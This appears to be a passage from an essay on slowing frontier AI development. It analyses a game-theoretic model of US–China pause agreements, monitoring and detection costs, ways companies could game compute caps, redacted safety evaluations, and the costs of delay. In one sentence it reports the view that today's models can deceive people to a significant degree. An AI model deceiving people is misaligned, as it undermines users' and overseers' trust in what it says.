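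The follower would take longer to catch up if it did less research of its own or if less knowledge reached it. This supports pairing domestic limits with better security and controls on chip exports. Amodei takes a similar view in his second essay, arguing, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks the lead is far too short for the many years of slowdown that would make the risk very low, so the AI Futures Project wants to pause early and then try to negotiate a deal with China.

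### Agreements have a clock

If both countries stop improving their AI, neither falls behind, but each must be able to catch the other cheating. Gan argues that this gets harder over time because compute keeps growing during the pause. The capability gap stays the same while the follower gains unused capacity to close it.

| Months since the pause began | Time for a cheating follower to catch up | Detection rate needed to deter it |
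|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.38 a year |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.53 a year |
| 18.9 | 6.9 months | 0.67 a year |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.80 a year |

An inspection system that takes ten months to discover a secret programme would be quick enough at the start. At month 12 it would be too slow, because a follower that started cheating then would take the lead after 8.6 months. (Gan calls the catch-up time, less any time needed to restart, a "response window", but it runs from the start of cheating to the loss of the lead, not from a warning to a dangerous capability.)

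The last column comes from a simple bet. Gan assigns a value of 2.5 to cooperation, 3.2 to successful cheating and 1.0 to an open race, which is what follows if the cheat is caught in time. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of getting caught is at least (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or 32%. If inspectors would discover an ongoing secret programme at an average rate of *m* a month, the chance that they find it within *w* months is

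1 − e^(−mw)

This reaches 32% when *m* is 0.383 ÷ *w*. As the catch-up time *w* shrinks, inspectors have to find violations faster.

More intensive monitoring also costs more. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing and will not pay more than that for monitoring. At Gan's assumed costs, they will pay for at most 0.67 detections a year, so after month 18.9, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. If both countries also commit to the same verified safety research, the agreement can last until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.

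These dates are a problem for the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. In the model, that pause would need cheaper monitoring, faster responses or stronger safety commitments to last the full five years. The catch-up time shrinks because compute grows, so also freezing the supply of compute would stop it from shrinking further.

The dates shouldn't be taken as forecasts. Gan says no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and strategic control, and mutual racing remains a possible outcome even when cooperation is feasible. The model also treats a temporary lead as decisive. In the calibration, a follower that cheats from the beginning overtakes the frozen leader, but the leader then restarts and still reaches the end of takeoff first.

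The standard of deterrence is also low. With a 32% chance of detection, a country that cheated would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that success rate to 10% at the start of the pause would take about 0.19 detections a month, roughly three and a half times what either country would pay for. The general mechanism is more convincing than the numbers. If compute keeps growing, inspections that were fast enough at the start of a pause may later be too slow.

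### Evasion and confidential evidence

Companies could also cheat on domestic rules. Leicht thinks that limits on inputs such as compute are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but that they are also fairly easy to game. A company might label capability research as safety research, or train new models on conversations from serving customers.

Larsen and Dean would make companies log every job on their chips, classify it, and publish the totals after an independent audit. Anything that makes AI more capable would count towards the cap, including work that also improves safety and customer conversations that feed into training. They concede that the boundary is hard to define and that they aren't very confident in the details. The proposal for published safety research partly addresses this problem. If everyone can see the code and results, a company gains less by hiding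 capability research in its safety work, and outsiders can spot the worst violations.

A different weakness of a rule based on the growth rate is that the companies hold the best evidence about growth, as the redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic showed. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as a way to protect commercially sensitive details. This is a serious argument, since publishing such details could speed up the progress that pacing is meant to slow.

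Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a model has crossed the research threshold and the company's public risk report omits important information. The reviewer must receive the report with only the redactions needed to comply with the law or protect the company's legal rights, and must comment publicly on whether the redactions in the public version are justified. But Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, so wrongly deciding that it hasn't could also remove the requirement for a review. A government that relied on this threshold would do better to have someone else decide.

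Companies could publish audited compute totals more easily than benchmark scores or internal experiments, because the totals would reveal less about research methods. The totals could also reassure people who doubt the companies' motives. The technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, suggests that pacing may be sincere but would also be strategically useful to the leading labs. Verification can show whether a company has slowed down, even if its motives remain unclear.

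### The cost of time and what to do with it

Slower progress would also delay the benefits of AI. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes of a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, even a one-year delay would mean that many people die of diseases that could have been cured.

A temporary slowdown delays the benefits of AI less than a permanent one. If capabilities grow at half speed for two years and then return to their old rate, everything afterwards arrives one year late. If the rate were halved permanently, a cure that was ten years away would take twenty. Slowing down only during the most dangerous period would therefore cause much less delay, if people could tell when that period was beginning and ending.

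A compute cap would also give more people access to today's AI. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of a company's compute used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%, or about 2.7 times as much. The added access would be worth more if today's models could already speed up medical research than if finding cures required better models. Leicht adds that slower progress might help the industry too, since governments that feel overwhelmed could crack down far more harshly.

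The remaining objection is that people might waste the time gained by slowing down. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying alignment on them would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models show these problems, so researchers have something to study, and Amodei believes an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. The public would also have more time to decide how society should use AI.

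In Gan's model, the benefit of slowing down depends heavily on what the extra time achieves. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later capability level by about 64%. After a two-year pause by both countries, the chance of catastrophe is 7% if the first country to finish takeoff ends the danger from both, but 79% if the other country continues to the end of its own takeoff. Gan fitted these figures to a scenario, so they are not evidence of how quickly safety research works.

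Larsen and Dean don't expect a year of safety research to be enough, so they would use the year gained from a compute cap to set up a more durable policy. Amodei hopes to gain at least a year. The AI Futures Project estimates that the delays Anthropic has adopted so far would provide a few weeks.
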